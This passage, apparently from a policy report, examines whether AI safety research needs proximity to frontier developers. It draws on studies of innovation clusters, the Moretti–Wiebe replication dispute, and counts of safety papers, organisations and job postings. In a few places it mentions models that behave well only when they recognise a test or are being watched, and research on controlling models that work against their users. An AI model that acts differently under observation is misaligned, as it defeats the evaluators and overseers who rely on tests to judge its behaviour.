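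Atkin and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, a quantity that raises or lowers the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. For meetings between Apple and Google, for example, their instrument was how often staff from Apple's neighbours met staff from Google's neighbours. If the neighbours' staff often visit the same shopping centre, Apple's and Google's staff probably do too, because they live and commute in the same areas. The researchers left out pairs of neighbours whose industries had ever cited each other or did significant business together. They also ignored meetings within 5 km of either firm, since a firm might choose its office because of nearby cafés.

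With this correction, 25% fewer meetings led to 7.9% fewer citations between firms. In a simpler comparison without the instrument, accounting for meetings removed 62% of the apparent effect of distance. This suggests distance matters in Silicon Valley largely because it keeps people from running into each other. Atkin and colleagues also estimated that if a quarter of office workers stayed at home permanently, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%.

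They argue that unplanned meetings drive the result. To test this, they built one instrument from meetings during working hours and another from meetings on evenings and weekends, when people are less likely to arrange business. The two estimates were statistically indistinguishable, though this is weaker evidence than showing that there is no difference. They think most useful chance meetings are between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who meet in a queue for coffee. If so, a visiting evaluator who already knows people in San Francisco would gain more from a month there than one who knows nobody.

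The instrument fails if similar people work in neighbouring firms, go to the same places and also cite each other for reasons other than meeting. Atkin and colleagues controlled for differences in workers' education, income and race, which changed the estimates little, but they could not control for every similarity. They also can't tell whether meetings create new citations or only redirect them from one firm to another. They studied one region, known for conversations about work between employees of competing firms, so the effect may be weaker in London or Singapore.

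### What the pandemic removed

In 2020, most of these encounters stopped almost at once. Gaetani, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?*, examined all published American patent applications from 2011 to 2021. They scored each application's novelty by counting pairs of words that had never appeared together in an earlier patent. Before the pandemic, the most novel inventions from densely populated places scored much higher than the most novel ones from sparsely populated places, a gap they call the density premium.

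In 2020 and 2021 the premium fell by 18.5% for each place's top 1% of inventions and by 22.9% for the top 5%. Neither the number of patents nor the novelty of a typical patent fell more in dense places than elsewhere. Differences in how much commuting fell accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the drop in the premium, and differences in restaurant visits for about a third. These shares overlap because people who stay at home also go to restaurants less.

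Two further results bear on tacit knowledge. The premium fell more for technologically complex inventions, whose details are presumably harder to explain over a video call. It also fell about as much for teams whose members all lived in different places as for teams with members who lived near each other. If the main problem had been that teammates could no longer meet, the premium should have fallen more for teams with members who lived near each other. Gaetani and colleagues conclude that people outside the team are an important source of novel ideas.

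The main result depends on measuring the decline in absolute terms. Suppose a dense town scores 1,000 and a village scores 500. If the pandemic reduces both scores by the same 10%, the gap between them still shrinks from 500 to 450. When Gaetani and colleagues measured percentage changes, they found no significant difference between dense and sparse places. They defend the absolute measure by arguing that lost encounters should mainly affect exceptional inventions. This is reasonable, but the data don't rule out an equal proportional decline everywhere.

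They also describe the loss as temporary and expect cities to keep their advantage. Their data end in 2021, before most offices had settled on new working arrangements, so the recovery is a forecast. The study provides stronger evidence that remote work was an adequate substitute for in-person work in most invention than that it permanently harmed the rest.

### Moretti's clusters and Wiebe's corrections

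*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) examined whether larger clusters make their members more productive, a separate question from whether neighbours cite each other. It followed 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest clusters contained 69% of the country's inventors in computer science and 77% of those in semiconductors. Moretti concluded that inventors who moved to a city with many others in their field then produced more and better patents.

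The central estimate is an elasticity of 0.0676, which relates an inventor's yearly patents to the size of the local cluster:

patents ∝ (cluster size)^0.0676

Doubling the size of a cluster is associated with about 5% more patents per inventor (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048). The comparison controls for lasting differences between inventors, but it can't rule out that people move to large clusters when their careers are already advancing quickly, or that a local subsidy both attracts inventors and pays for more patents.

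Moretti tested the first possibility with an event study, which tracks people's average output in each year before and after an event, in this case a move to another city. If cluster size matters, output should be steady before the move and change afterwards, with the largest gains among those who moved to much larger clusters. If output was already rising before the move, ambitious people were probably choosing the larger clusters.

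To address the second possibility, Moretti built an instrumental variable from changes in the number of inventors firms employed in other cities. A company expanding its laboratories elsewhere will probably expand its local one too, for reasons unrelated to any local subsidy, so this growth should show the effect of cluster size alone.

Wiebe (2026), in a comment on Moretti's paper, found that both tests were faulty. The event study tracked inventors who moved but did not account for how much larger or smaller their new cluster was. When Wiebe included this change in size, the effect disappeared. The instrument was meant to measure year-to-year growth within a city, but Moretti's code had not sorted the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected the error, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

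Wiebe found further problems in the supplementary analysis, some of which change the results considerably:

| Question | Moretti's method | Wiebe's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of patents to cluster size | 0.0676 | 0.0588 |
| Effect of moving to a larger cluster | Positive | None detected |
| Effect using the instrument | Positive | Not significant |
| Elasticity of citations per patent | 0.112 | −0.077 |
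| Elasticity in the smallest quarter of clusters | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| Elasticity in the largest quarter of clusters | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The correlation between cluster size and the number of patents holds up, though it is slightly weaker, but Moretti's finding that larger clusters produce better patents does not. Some citation counts were zero, so Moretti added 0.00001 to every count before taking logarithms. This made the step from no citations to one count as much as a 40,000% increase further up the scale. When every additional citation counts equally, patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each. Wiebe suggests that companies in large clusters may file more weak patents for use in lawsuits.

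If the last two rows reflected cause and effect, growth would bring almost no benefit per person in a small cluster and a substantial benefit in a large one. A country with a dozen safety researchers would then gain little by hiring a dozen more. Wiebe even found that, outside the most productive tenth of inventors, output per person was lower in larger clusters. But these results are correlations, with the same weakness as the main one.

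Wiebe's results also don't show that clusters have no effect. Some apparent moves in the data are probably errors, such as two inventors in different cities who share a name and are mistaken for one person. Counting people who never moved as movers would hide a real effect. An estimate that isn't significant may also be imprecise. After the correction, as before 2021, there is a reliable correlation but no agreement on its cause.

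The error lasted partly because nobody had much reason to look for it. Wiebe explains in *Moretti replication published in AER* that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had commissioned a small extension of the paper, which was its main evidence on technology clusters when deciding how to fund housing policy work. Wiebe wrote to Moretti in July 2023 and received no answer, though Moretti later refereed the comment for the journal and made useful suggestions. The blog post *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026) reported in March that the comment had been accepted, and the American Economic Review (2026) published it in its July issue. A government relying only on the 2021 paper would have seen a much stronger case for backing large clusters than the data support.

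### Inventors who move because of taxes

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) is a newer study that approaches the same question through state income taxes. It covers 716 American commuting zones from 1977 to 2009 and 9,178 moves by top inventors, defined as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. Tax differences between states influence where top inventors live, so Murata and Nakajima used those differences to predict how many would arrive in each zone. They then tested whether zones with more predicted arrivals went on to produce more patents. Their key assumption is that taxes in New Jersey, for example, affect patenting in Silicon Valley only by prompting top inventors to move there.

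One additional top inventor raised the output of inventors already in the zone by 6%. Among local inventors who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer, the gain was 4%. The 4% figure is the closest measure yet of Marshall's ideas "in the air", because it excludes colleagues who learn from the newcomer at work.

The 6% rise in local output per top inventor can't apply equally everywhere. The zone around Santa Clara gained about 22 top inventors a year on average, and if each had raised local output by 6%, it would have more than doubled in a typical year. The figure probably describes ordinary places better than Silicon Valley.

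The assumption about taxes may not hold. High taxes on top earners also drive away executives and investors, whose arrival in another state might raise patenting there without any exchange of ideas between inventors. A recession might also lead a state to raise taxes while sending business to competitors elsewhere. Moretti's case is another reason to be cautious about a single unreplicated result from a complicated instrument. But if one experienced newcomer can raise the output of people they have no direct connection to, recruiting a few evaluators from frontier developers could benefit a deploying region beyond the work those evaluators do themselves.

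### University scientists

Proximity looks much less important in studies of academic science. When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, some German university departments lost several eminent members and others lost none. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. Those who had lost distinguished colleagues in their own department were no less productive afterwards than those who had not.

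Waldinger's study is a stronger test than most because the dismissals were large and had nothing to do with the research plans of those who stayed, though the turmoil in German universities in the 1930s may have hidden smaller effects. One explanation for the lack of a detectable effect is that an established physicist's closest intellectual colleagues often worked in other cities and communicated by letter and through journals. Students depended more on the people around them. In *Quality Matters* (2010), an earlier paper, Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers when their department lost its best professors.

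*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, but being in the same place made little difference. These scientists had supplied ideas to other specialists, and those ideas had evidently reached distant colleagues as well as nearby ones.

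This result comes from a different group of people than the study of inventors' deaths, which may be why the two seem to conflict. Azoulay and colleagues measured the output of co-authors, who already knew the star well enough to have written a paper with them. Balsmeier and colleagues excluded citations by co-inventors and counted those by everyone else in the area. Both results make sense if people need to be near each other to get to know one another, but can then exchange ideas from almost anywhere.

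More direct evidence supports this reading. Gaetani and colleagues describe a study by Catalini (2018) of a French research institution that had to relocate its laboratories more or less at random. Laboratories that became neighbours were more likely to start working together, but those that were separated continued their existing collaborations. The pandemic data support this reading less clearly, since teams whose members lived near each other were more likely to stop working together than teams that were already spread out. The local teams had presumably relied on meeting in person and had to change their habits suddenly, while the remote teams already knew how to work at a distance.

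New contacts don't always lead to cooperation. Gaetani and colleagues also cite Lane and co-authors (2021), who arranged random face-to-face encounters at a scientific conference. Scientists whose interests overlapped moderately later collaborated more, but those in the same field collaborated less, apparently because they saw each other as competitors. A city where safety researchers all test the same models for the same dangers may therefore produce fewer joint projects than expected for its size.

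In the largest study of remote science, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu examined the type of work rather than the amount. They analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half century and found that teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce work that changed the direction of a field. Remote team members more often worked on late technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less often on coming up with the idea or designing the study.

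Teams choose whether to work remotely, so this is a correlation, however large the sample. A group may recruit a distant specialist because the idea is settled and only a technical job remains. In that case, the project would not have produced a breakthrough even if the team had worked together in person. The study by Gaetani and colleagues is a useful check because the pandemic forced people apart regardless of what they were working on. It has a different weakness, the doubt about percentages, but it also found that the most novel work suffered while ordinary work continued.

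### Which safety work needs neighbours

AI safety research involves both kinds of work, sometimes within a single project. Suppose researchers suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. At first they have a few odd transcripts and disagree about what they mean. They have to work out whether the behaviour is deliberate, a side effect of the training data or a coincidence, and which experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Most of this happens in conversation, and much of it leads nowhere. It resembles the conceptual stage of research, in which remote teams contribute least.

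Once the researchers have agreed on a test, written the software and published both, other people can run the test on new models, translate it into other languages, look for flaws in it and adapt it for hospitals or banks. They need skill and may need to ask the original team questions, but they don't need to live nearby. This work is closer to the ordinary invention that continued undisturbed in 2020.

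By this standard, the work that is easiest to do at a distance includes running established evaluations, reproducing published results on open-weight models, improving test software and studying the inner workings of models with public tools. Recognising a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described before is among the hardest, as is deciding which dangers are worth testing for. Much alignment research starts with these harder tasks, because researchers often can't yet say precisely what they are looking for. Evaluation includes more codified work, but designing a new evaluation is as conceptual as anything in alignment.

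Safety researchers at universities and charities probably resemble Azoulay's life scientists more than Atkin's Silicon Valley engineers, because they often share even half-finished ideas on public web forums, where readers anywhere can quickly object. The resemblance is weaker for safety teams inside frontier developers, who often can't discuss an unreleased model in public but may hint at its problems to a friend over lunch.

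The evidence on students and new collaborators suggests that when researchers spend time in a cluster matters more than whether they live there permanently. Young researchers probably gain most from a few years in an existing cluster, where they can learn to recognize a good research question and meet future co-authors. Established researchers can do much of the same work from home and return when a new project begins. This is a reason for a government with a limited budget to fund long visits at the start of a joint project rather than a ceremonial meeting at the end.

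If this division is right, the first papers on a new safety problem should come from fewer places than the follow-up work. Counting all safety papers alike would then make the field look more dispersed than its sources of new ideas are.

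## Where AI safety papers are written

The most detailed count of AI safety papers by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. It covers articles from 2019 to 2024 that have an English title or abstract, and counts each one once for every country where at least one author works.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of highly cited articles |
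|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 4% |
| Singapore | outside top ten | – | – | – | 3% |

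Highly cited articles are the most cited 10% of each year's articles. The United States has a larger lead in these than in safety articles in general, but its output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. India's output grew almost sixteenfold, though its average article has few citations so far. Australia has the most citations per article in the top ten. Singapore's highly cited articles average 227 citations, second only to the American average of 235.

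### What counts as a safety article

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes alignment, but also bias, explainability and robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious). A paper on whether a car's camera recognises a stop sign in fog would qualify. The definition leaves out most policy research and most work on privacy.

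The company rankings show how broad this is. Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Companies contribute little to the total. The top ten have at most 1,787 articles between them, about 3% of the world's, so counting developers' own staff creates little overlap here, and the country counts mainly describe universities.

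A classifier decided which articles to include. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used some of them to build it. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its corpus, in a test, 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety research were safety research, and it found 80% of all the safety articles. People also found it hard to decide what counts as safety research. Two researchers who independently labelled the same 256 articles agreed on 75% of them.

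Many records lack author affiliations. Under the counting rules in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its Research Almanac, these articles count toward the world total but not toward any country, so every national share in the table is too low. The undercount may be large, because OpenAlex, one of the Observatory's sources, has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications (Hung 2025, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*).

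### Why the American share kept falling

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three different figures for the American share of AI safety articles. *The state of global AI safety research* put it at 40% for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% for 2018 to 2023. The current figure is 21%. China's share was 12% all three times.

A country can't easily lose half its share of a six-year total when the period moves forward by only two years. The second edition implies about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000). The third edition has only 11,829, even though it covers a later period, when American output was still rising. Some American articles must have been dropped from the count or credited to other countries.

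The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* gives the likely reason. In October 2025 the Observatory rebuilt its data on where authors work, which added millions of affiliations but also corrected errors and lowered some countries' counts. It also dropped the Web of Science database, losing about 7% of its publications, spread fairly evenly across regions.

The drop from 40% to 30% came before that update. Between those two editions, the world total grew by about 15,000 articles and the American count by only about 1,500. Either almost all the added articles came from other countries, or many of them had no affiliation data. The second explanation is more plausible, because the American share of highly cited articles also fell, from 58% to 44%. The three figures are therefore poor evidence of American decline, and comparisons within one edition are safer.

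### Which countries specialise in safety

A country with many AI researchers will publish many safety papers even if it has no particular interest in safety. The location quotient corrects for this by dividing a place's share of one activity by its share of a wider activity:

location quotient = share of world safety articles ÷ share of world AI articles

A quotient above 1 means the country specialises in safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits the United States with 14% of all AI articles from 2019 to 2024 and China with 25%. The American quotient is 21 ÷ 14 = 1.5, and the Chinese quotient is 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48.

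Rounding makes this method too imprecise for smaller countries. Britain's share of both totals rounds to 4%, so its quotient could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3. The article counts are more exact. Together with the published percentages, they imply that about 3.1% of the world's AI articles concern safety. In Britain the proportion is 2,471 ÷ 77,219, or 3.2%, so its quotient is about 1.0. The same calculation works for the other countries.

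| Country | Safety as a share of its AI articles | Quotient, all articles | Quotient, highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 3.9% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Australia | at least 2.9% | at least 0.9 | 0.9 |
| South Korea | under 2.0% | under 0.7 | 0.5 |
| China | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Singapore | unknown | unknown | 1.0 to 2.4 |

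Some entries are ranges because the Observatory lists only the top ten countries for each topic. Australia isn't among the top ten for AI, so it must have fewer AI articles than France, which is tenth with 40,424. Singapore must have fewer highly cited AI articles than Saudi Arabia, which is tenth with 5,198, but it has at least 2,244, because Nanyang Technological University alone has that many.

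Classification errors probably make countries look more alike than they are. If the 27% of articles wrongly marked as safety research come from each country in proportion to its AI research, they pull every quotient towards 1. Without them the American quotient would be about 1.7 and the Chinese one about 0.3.

Hosting a frontier developer does not appear to be the main reason a country specialises in safety, since the countries with developers are not consistently at the top of the table. The United States is at the top, but Germany comes next, even though Stanford HAI listed no notable German model in 2025. South Korea had five notable models and is near the bottom. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has an average quotient overall and a below-average one for highly cited work.

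Germany probably ranks as high as it does largely because the count defines AI safety broadly. The Technical University of Munich has 340 safety articles and Bosch has 93, and a country that makes cars and industrial machinery has good reason to study whether AI fails in unfamiliar conditions. The same definition may obscure Britain's contribution if British researchers concentrate on alignment and evaluation, which make up a small part of the total.

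### China has developers but few safety papers

China is the strongest evidence against the idea that frontier development brings safety research. It has the second-largest group of frontier developers, but safety makes up only about half as much of its AI research as it does worldwide (a quotient of 0.48). The quotient was also 0.48 for 2017 to 2022, based on the all-AI shares in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*.

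The Observatory doesn't cover most research published only in Chinese. But those articles are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the quotient, so including them would change it only if a different proportion of them were about safety. The quotient would also be misleadingly low if the Observatory overstated China's share of all AI research. That seems unlikely, because Hung divided the credit for joint papers among the countries involved and still found that China's share had reached nearly 36% by 2025, among papers with known affiliations.

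The subjects Chinese researchers choose may explain part of the gap. The Observatory found that they put a larger share of their effort into robotics, and especially computer vision, than American researchers do. A large research system that works mainly on computer vision can have many safety researchers and still have a low quotient.

The proportion of AI articles that are about safety also varies widely within China. It is 4.1% at Tsinghua University in Beijing, close to the American average, but 1.9% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes nearly twice as many AI articles. Tsinghua has 145 highly cited safety articles, the most of any organisation in the world, compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon University.

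Chinese companies that train large models devote a larger share of their papers to safety than the country as a whole. The share is 4.8% at Tencent, 4.2% at Baidu and 3.4% at Alibaba, compared with 1.5% nationally. American companies show the same pattern, with 7.0% at Microsoft and 7.1% at Meta, compared with 4.5% nationally. Companies that build models therefore seem more interested in safety, although they may simply be more willing to publish safety research than work on their products. In China, that interest has not spread far enough through the universities to raise the national share to the world average.

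Between 2019 and 2024, China's output of AI safety research grew by 365% and its total AI research output by 119%, so safety's share of the country's AI research more than doubled. In the United States, that share rose by about a quarter.

### Australia and Singapore publish well-cited work

Australia and Singapore have no frontier AI developer, but about 19% of Australian safety articles and at least 18% of Singaporean ones are highly cited, compared with 14% of American ones.

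Their success seems to come from being good at AI research generally. At least 20% of Australia's AI articles are highly cited, so its safety work does no better than the rest. A rough outside check also puts Australia's quotient close to 1. The Australian Government's *Australia’s artificial intelligence ecosystem* counts 93,302 AI-related publications from 2015 to 2024, and The Day After AI's *Australia Ranked 10th in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI* reports that Australia's share of the world total fell from 2.6% to 1.9% over that period. Its share of safety articles is 2.1%, which would put the quotient between 0.8 and 1.1.

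Singapore shows somewhat more sign of specialising in safety. In the Observatory's data, it ranks 13th in the world for safety articles and 10th for citations to them, compared with 18th and 13th for AI as a whole (Verstappen, 2025, *AI Research in Singapore*). It ranks higher still for research on large language models, at 9th and 8th, a useful strength for a region that wants to evaluate imported models.

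Two features of Singapore's record make it harder to copy. One university, Nanyang, contributed to 75 of the country's 165 highly cited safety articles. Much of Singapore's AI research is also done with researchers in countries that do have frontier developers. Singapore has produced over 10,000 AI articles with Chinese co-authors since 2010, almost twice as many as with Americans, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled*. Because a joint article counts in full for each country, Singapore's totals include work partly done in Beijing or California.

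The two countries are good evidence that a deploying region can publish influential safety research, if safety is defined broadly. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in alignment and frontier evaluation, which the Observatory doesn't count separately.

### Safety papers at the leading conferences

In 2026 a team made a narrower count of safety papers at machine learning's three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019, based on titles and abstracts. The team gave fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary AI systems their own categories, so "safety" here means something closer to alignment research and evaluation. The model put 2,328 papers in the safety category.

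| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team credited papers to organisations, not countries, and counted them in two ways. When it credited each paper only to the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counted every paper on which an organisation's staff appeared, Google DeepMind came first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

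Mila's position partly reflects a lenient rule. The classifier could credit Mila with a paper that Mila members had only co-authored or supervised, but it credited a company only when the company's staff had led the work. MATS also benefited, because a training programme could count as the lead organisation even if it appeared only in a paper's acknowledgements.

DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers but led only 42, so they were junior partners or advisers on most of the rest. Researchers outside the developers often have a collaborator inside one, who may know which problems matter in current models. If useful knowledge spreads this way, a region that deploys AI needs working relationships with developers' staff more than it needs a developer's office. Distance could still matter, because the studies of new collaborations found that they are easier to start in the same city.

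Of about 2,300 safety papers with available text, only about 600 had a confirmed link to any of the specialist safety organisations, training programmes or funders on the team's list. These linked papers made up 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026. Papers without a confirmed link accounted for about 85% of the growth between those years, although the team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations.

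Growth from outside the few specialist groups means that researchers can publish on safety at the top conferences without joining one. But the newcomers may well work near frontier developers, since a doctoral student at Stanford with no link to those groups also counts as an outsider. We can't tell without data on countries.

Philanthropic money is more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. A single funder's preferences could influence where specialist groups are based, but Open Philanthropy's money can't explain much of the field's recent growth, because those 120 papers are about 5% of the total.

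The conference papers mostly cover the safety research that is easiest to do far from a developer, so they are limited evidence about frontier access. Nearly half are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or alignment training, and researchers can do both on open-weight models. Only 55 are about evaluations of dangerous abilities, and 9 are about control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users. Much of the research that depends on the newest models appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts, which the team did not count.

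### Bias research is concentrated too

Research on AI bias rarely requires access to an unreleased model. Researchers can often use public records, for example, to study whether a court's risk-scoring software treats Black and white defendants differently. If access to frontier developers were the main cause of concentration, bias research should be spread much more widely than it is.

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 publications on AI bias and found that 48.7% had a first author in the United States, 7% in China, 7% in Britain and 6% in Germany. It also reports a Gini coefficient of 0.78 across the 52 countries with at least one paper, on a scale from 0 (every country publishes the same amount) to 1 (a single country publishes everything). Including the countries with no papers would raise the coefficient.

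The American share was highest, at 58.3%, in general work on defining fairness and reducing bias, which researchers in other areas use. China's share of that work was 1.3%. Access to developers hardly matters for this subject, so China's small share makes it more likely that its low output on safety reflects what Chinese universities and funders choose to support.

Companies play a similar part in both fields. In general fairness research, Google ranks first among institutions when all authors are counted, but counting only first authors cuts its share by about half and puts Carnegie Mellon first. Universities run most of the projects, and company researchers join them. So developers have some influence on bias research, even though it doesn't need their newest models.

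Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases with good coverage of richer countries, so some of the imbalance comes from the search. They doubt that a wider search would reverse it. Comparing their figures with the Observatory's can't show whether bias research is more concentrated than safety research, because the methods differ. Shrestha and colleagues selected papers by hand and emphasised first authors, while the Observatory used a classifier and credited every author's country. The two sets also overlap, because the Observatory counts research on bias as safety research.

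The comparison still weakens the case that proximity to developers explains the clustering. Strong universities, research funding and publishing in English can apparently concentrate a field in the United States even when restricted models play no part. The same factors probably explain some of the concentration in safety research, and a government can strengthen its universities and fund research without attracting a developer.

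### Evidence from real use

Few conference papers are about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used this narrow definition of safety and classified 69,290 papers with language models. The papers came from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including three devoted to AI ethics, and 2,182 of them met the definition. The share of such papers across all ten conferences reached 6.4% in 2025, close to the 6.1% at the three machine-learning conferences.

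| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 17 safety papers in six years drew on systems in actual use and about 9 on audits, compared with roughly 200 ethics papers for each. Safety researchers mostly test models on standard tasks and report a score. Silva argues more broadly that this leaves out the people AI harms, particularly Black communities, whom none of the safety papers named.

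Some of the gap comes from the definition, because Silva generally classed studies of social bias as ethics, and many studies of deployed systems are about discrimination. The classification also relied on titles and abstracts, so it missed any evidence that appeared only in the body of a paper. This affects ethics papers too, so the comparison between the two fields is more reliable than the exact percentages.

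Regions that deploy AI models have plenty of the missing evidence about how those models perform in use. A hospital in Dubai that uses an American model to summarise patient records can find out how often doctors correct the summaries, which errors they miss and whether the model does worse in Arabic. This work requires the hospital's cooperation, which a local health ministry is better placed to obtain than a laboratory in San Francisco. It doesn't require the model's weights or access before release.

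Some of this work has begun, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appears alongside summaries of two such projects. In one, participants from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific tried to make AI applications leak private data in English and regional languages, and found that protection was inconsistent and often inadequate outside English. In the other, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether AI agents could complete routine office tasks without leaking data. Both were staged tests, so they are a step towards evidence from real use but do not yet provide it.

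Exposure to a problem does not necessarily produce researchers who study it. People everywhere live with biased AI systems, yet nearly half of the papers on bias have an American first author. India produces 10% of the world's AI articles but led only about 3% of the bias papers. Health research was somewhat less concentrated, with an American share of 45% compared with 58% for general fairness work, perhaps because hospitals and patient records tie it to particular places.

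Studying how models are used in practice is also a limited way to enter the field. The evidence arrives after a model's release, and it is more likely to reveal a badly translated warning than a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Developers keep the fullest records of use, while a hospital has only its own. A ministry that wants this research would have to require hospitals to keep usable records, and it would then have to pay evaluators skilled enough to tell a fault in the model from a fault in how the staff use it.

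## Where safety researchers train and work

A ministry looking for such evaluators would hire from a small field. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with 620 full-time-equivalent staff. A second list has 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 full-time-equivalent staff. The compiler rounded the totals to 600 and 500, compared with estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

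### How many people the count misses

The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on safety. Readers who knew the organisations soon disputed some of the figures. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley is listed with 10 FTEs, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, but a member of its staff thought only about a quarter of its work belonged on the list. Apart Research is listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. China's AI Safety and Development Association is listed with 10, although it is a network of existing institutions and has no staff of its own.

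These errors partly cancel out. More seriously, the count covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out university researchers who work on alignment full time without calling it AI safety. There must be many of them, because the 620 people on the list could hardly have written all 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026.

The company figures also look low. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together account for only 90 of the technical FTEs, 40 of them at Anthropic. But Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship for safety researchers since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts then joined the company to work on safety full time. If that share holds for all 200, about 70 people will have joined Anthropic through the fellowship alone.

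Other developers employ hardly any safety researchers. In spring 2026 the training programme MATS commissioned a map of the whole field, including each organisation's headcount and spending, and the contractor found that DeepSeek and xAI had practically no safety teams. A city can therefore host a well-known AI developer and gain almost no safety jobs from it.

The same contractor ran into problems that any census of the field will have. Funders often hold posts at several organisations they support, so a census may count one person more than once, and it may leave out contractors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, found no reliable headcount for 2026. If the 21% annual growth in the 2025 data had continued, the listed organisations would have reached about 750 technical FTEs by September 2026. Including the missing company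 and university researchers, the total is probably in the low thousands.

The 2025 lists are an unreliable guide to where safety researchers work. China has one entry among the technical groups, a team of 10 at Peking University, although it ranks second to the United States in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of safety papers. AI Safety South Africa, which ran a research fellowship with the University of Cape Town, appears on neither list. Searches in English find groups in Berkeley more easily than groups in Beijing, so some of the apparent clustering comes from how the compiler searched.

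### Who advertises the jobs

Weronika (2026), a fellow on another training programme, Astra, analysed 3,654 job advertisements in AI safety and security from March 2023 to March 2026. They came from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A little under half fitted one of the employer types in the table.

| Employer | Postings | Postings asking for research skills |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 645 | 239 |
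| Non-profit organisations | 440 | 205 |
| Universities | 229 | 196 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 117 |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 69 |

Anthropic placed 253 of the developers' postings. Nearly half of the developers' postings asked for information security skills, which are used to protect models and company systems from theft and attack. Developers placed only 15% of all the postings that asked for research skills, so most advertised research jobs were with other employers. Developers' true share of research hiring is probably higher, because they also fill posts from their own staff and in closed hiring rounds.

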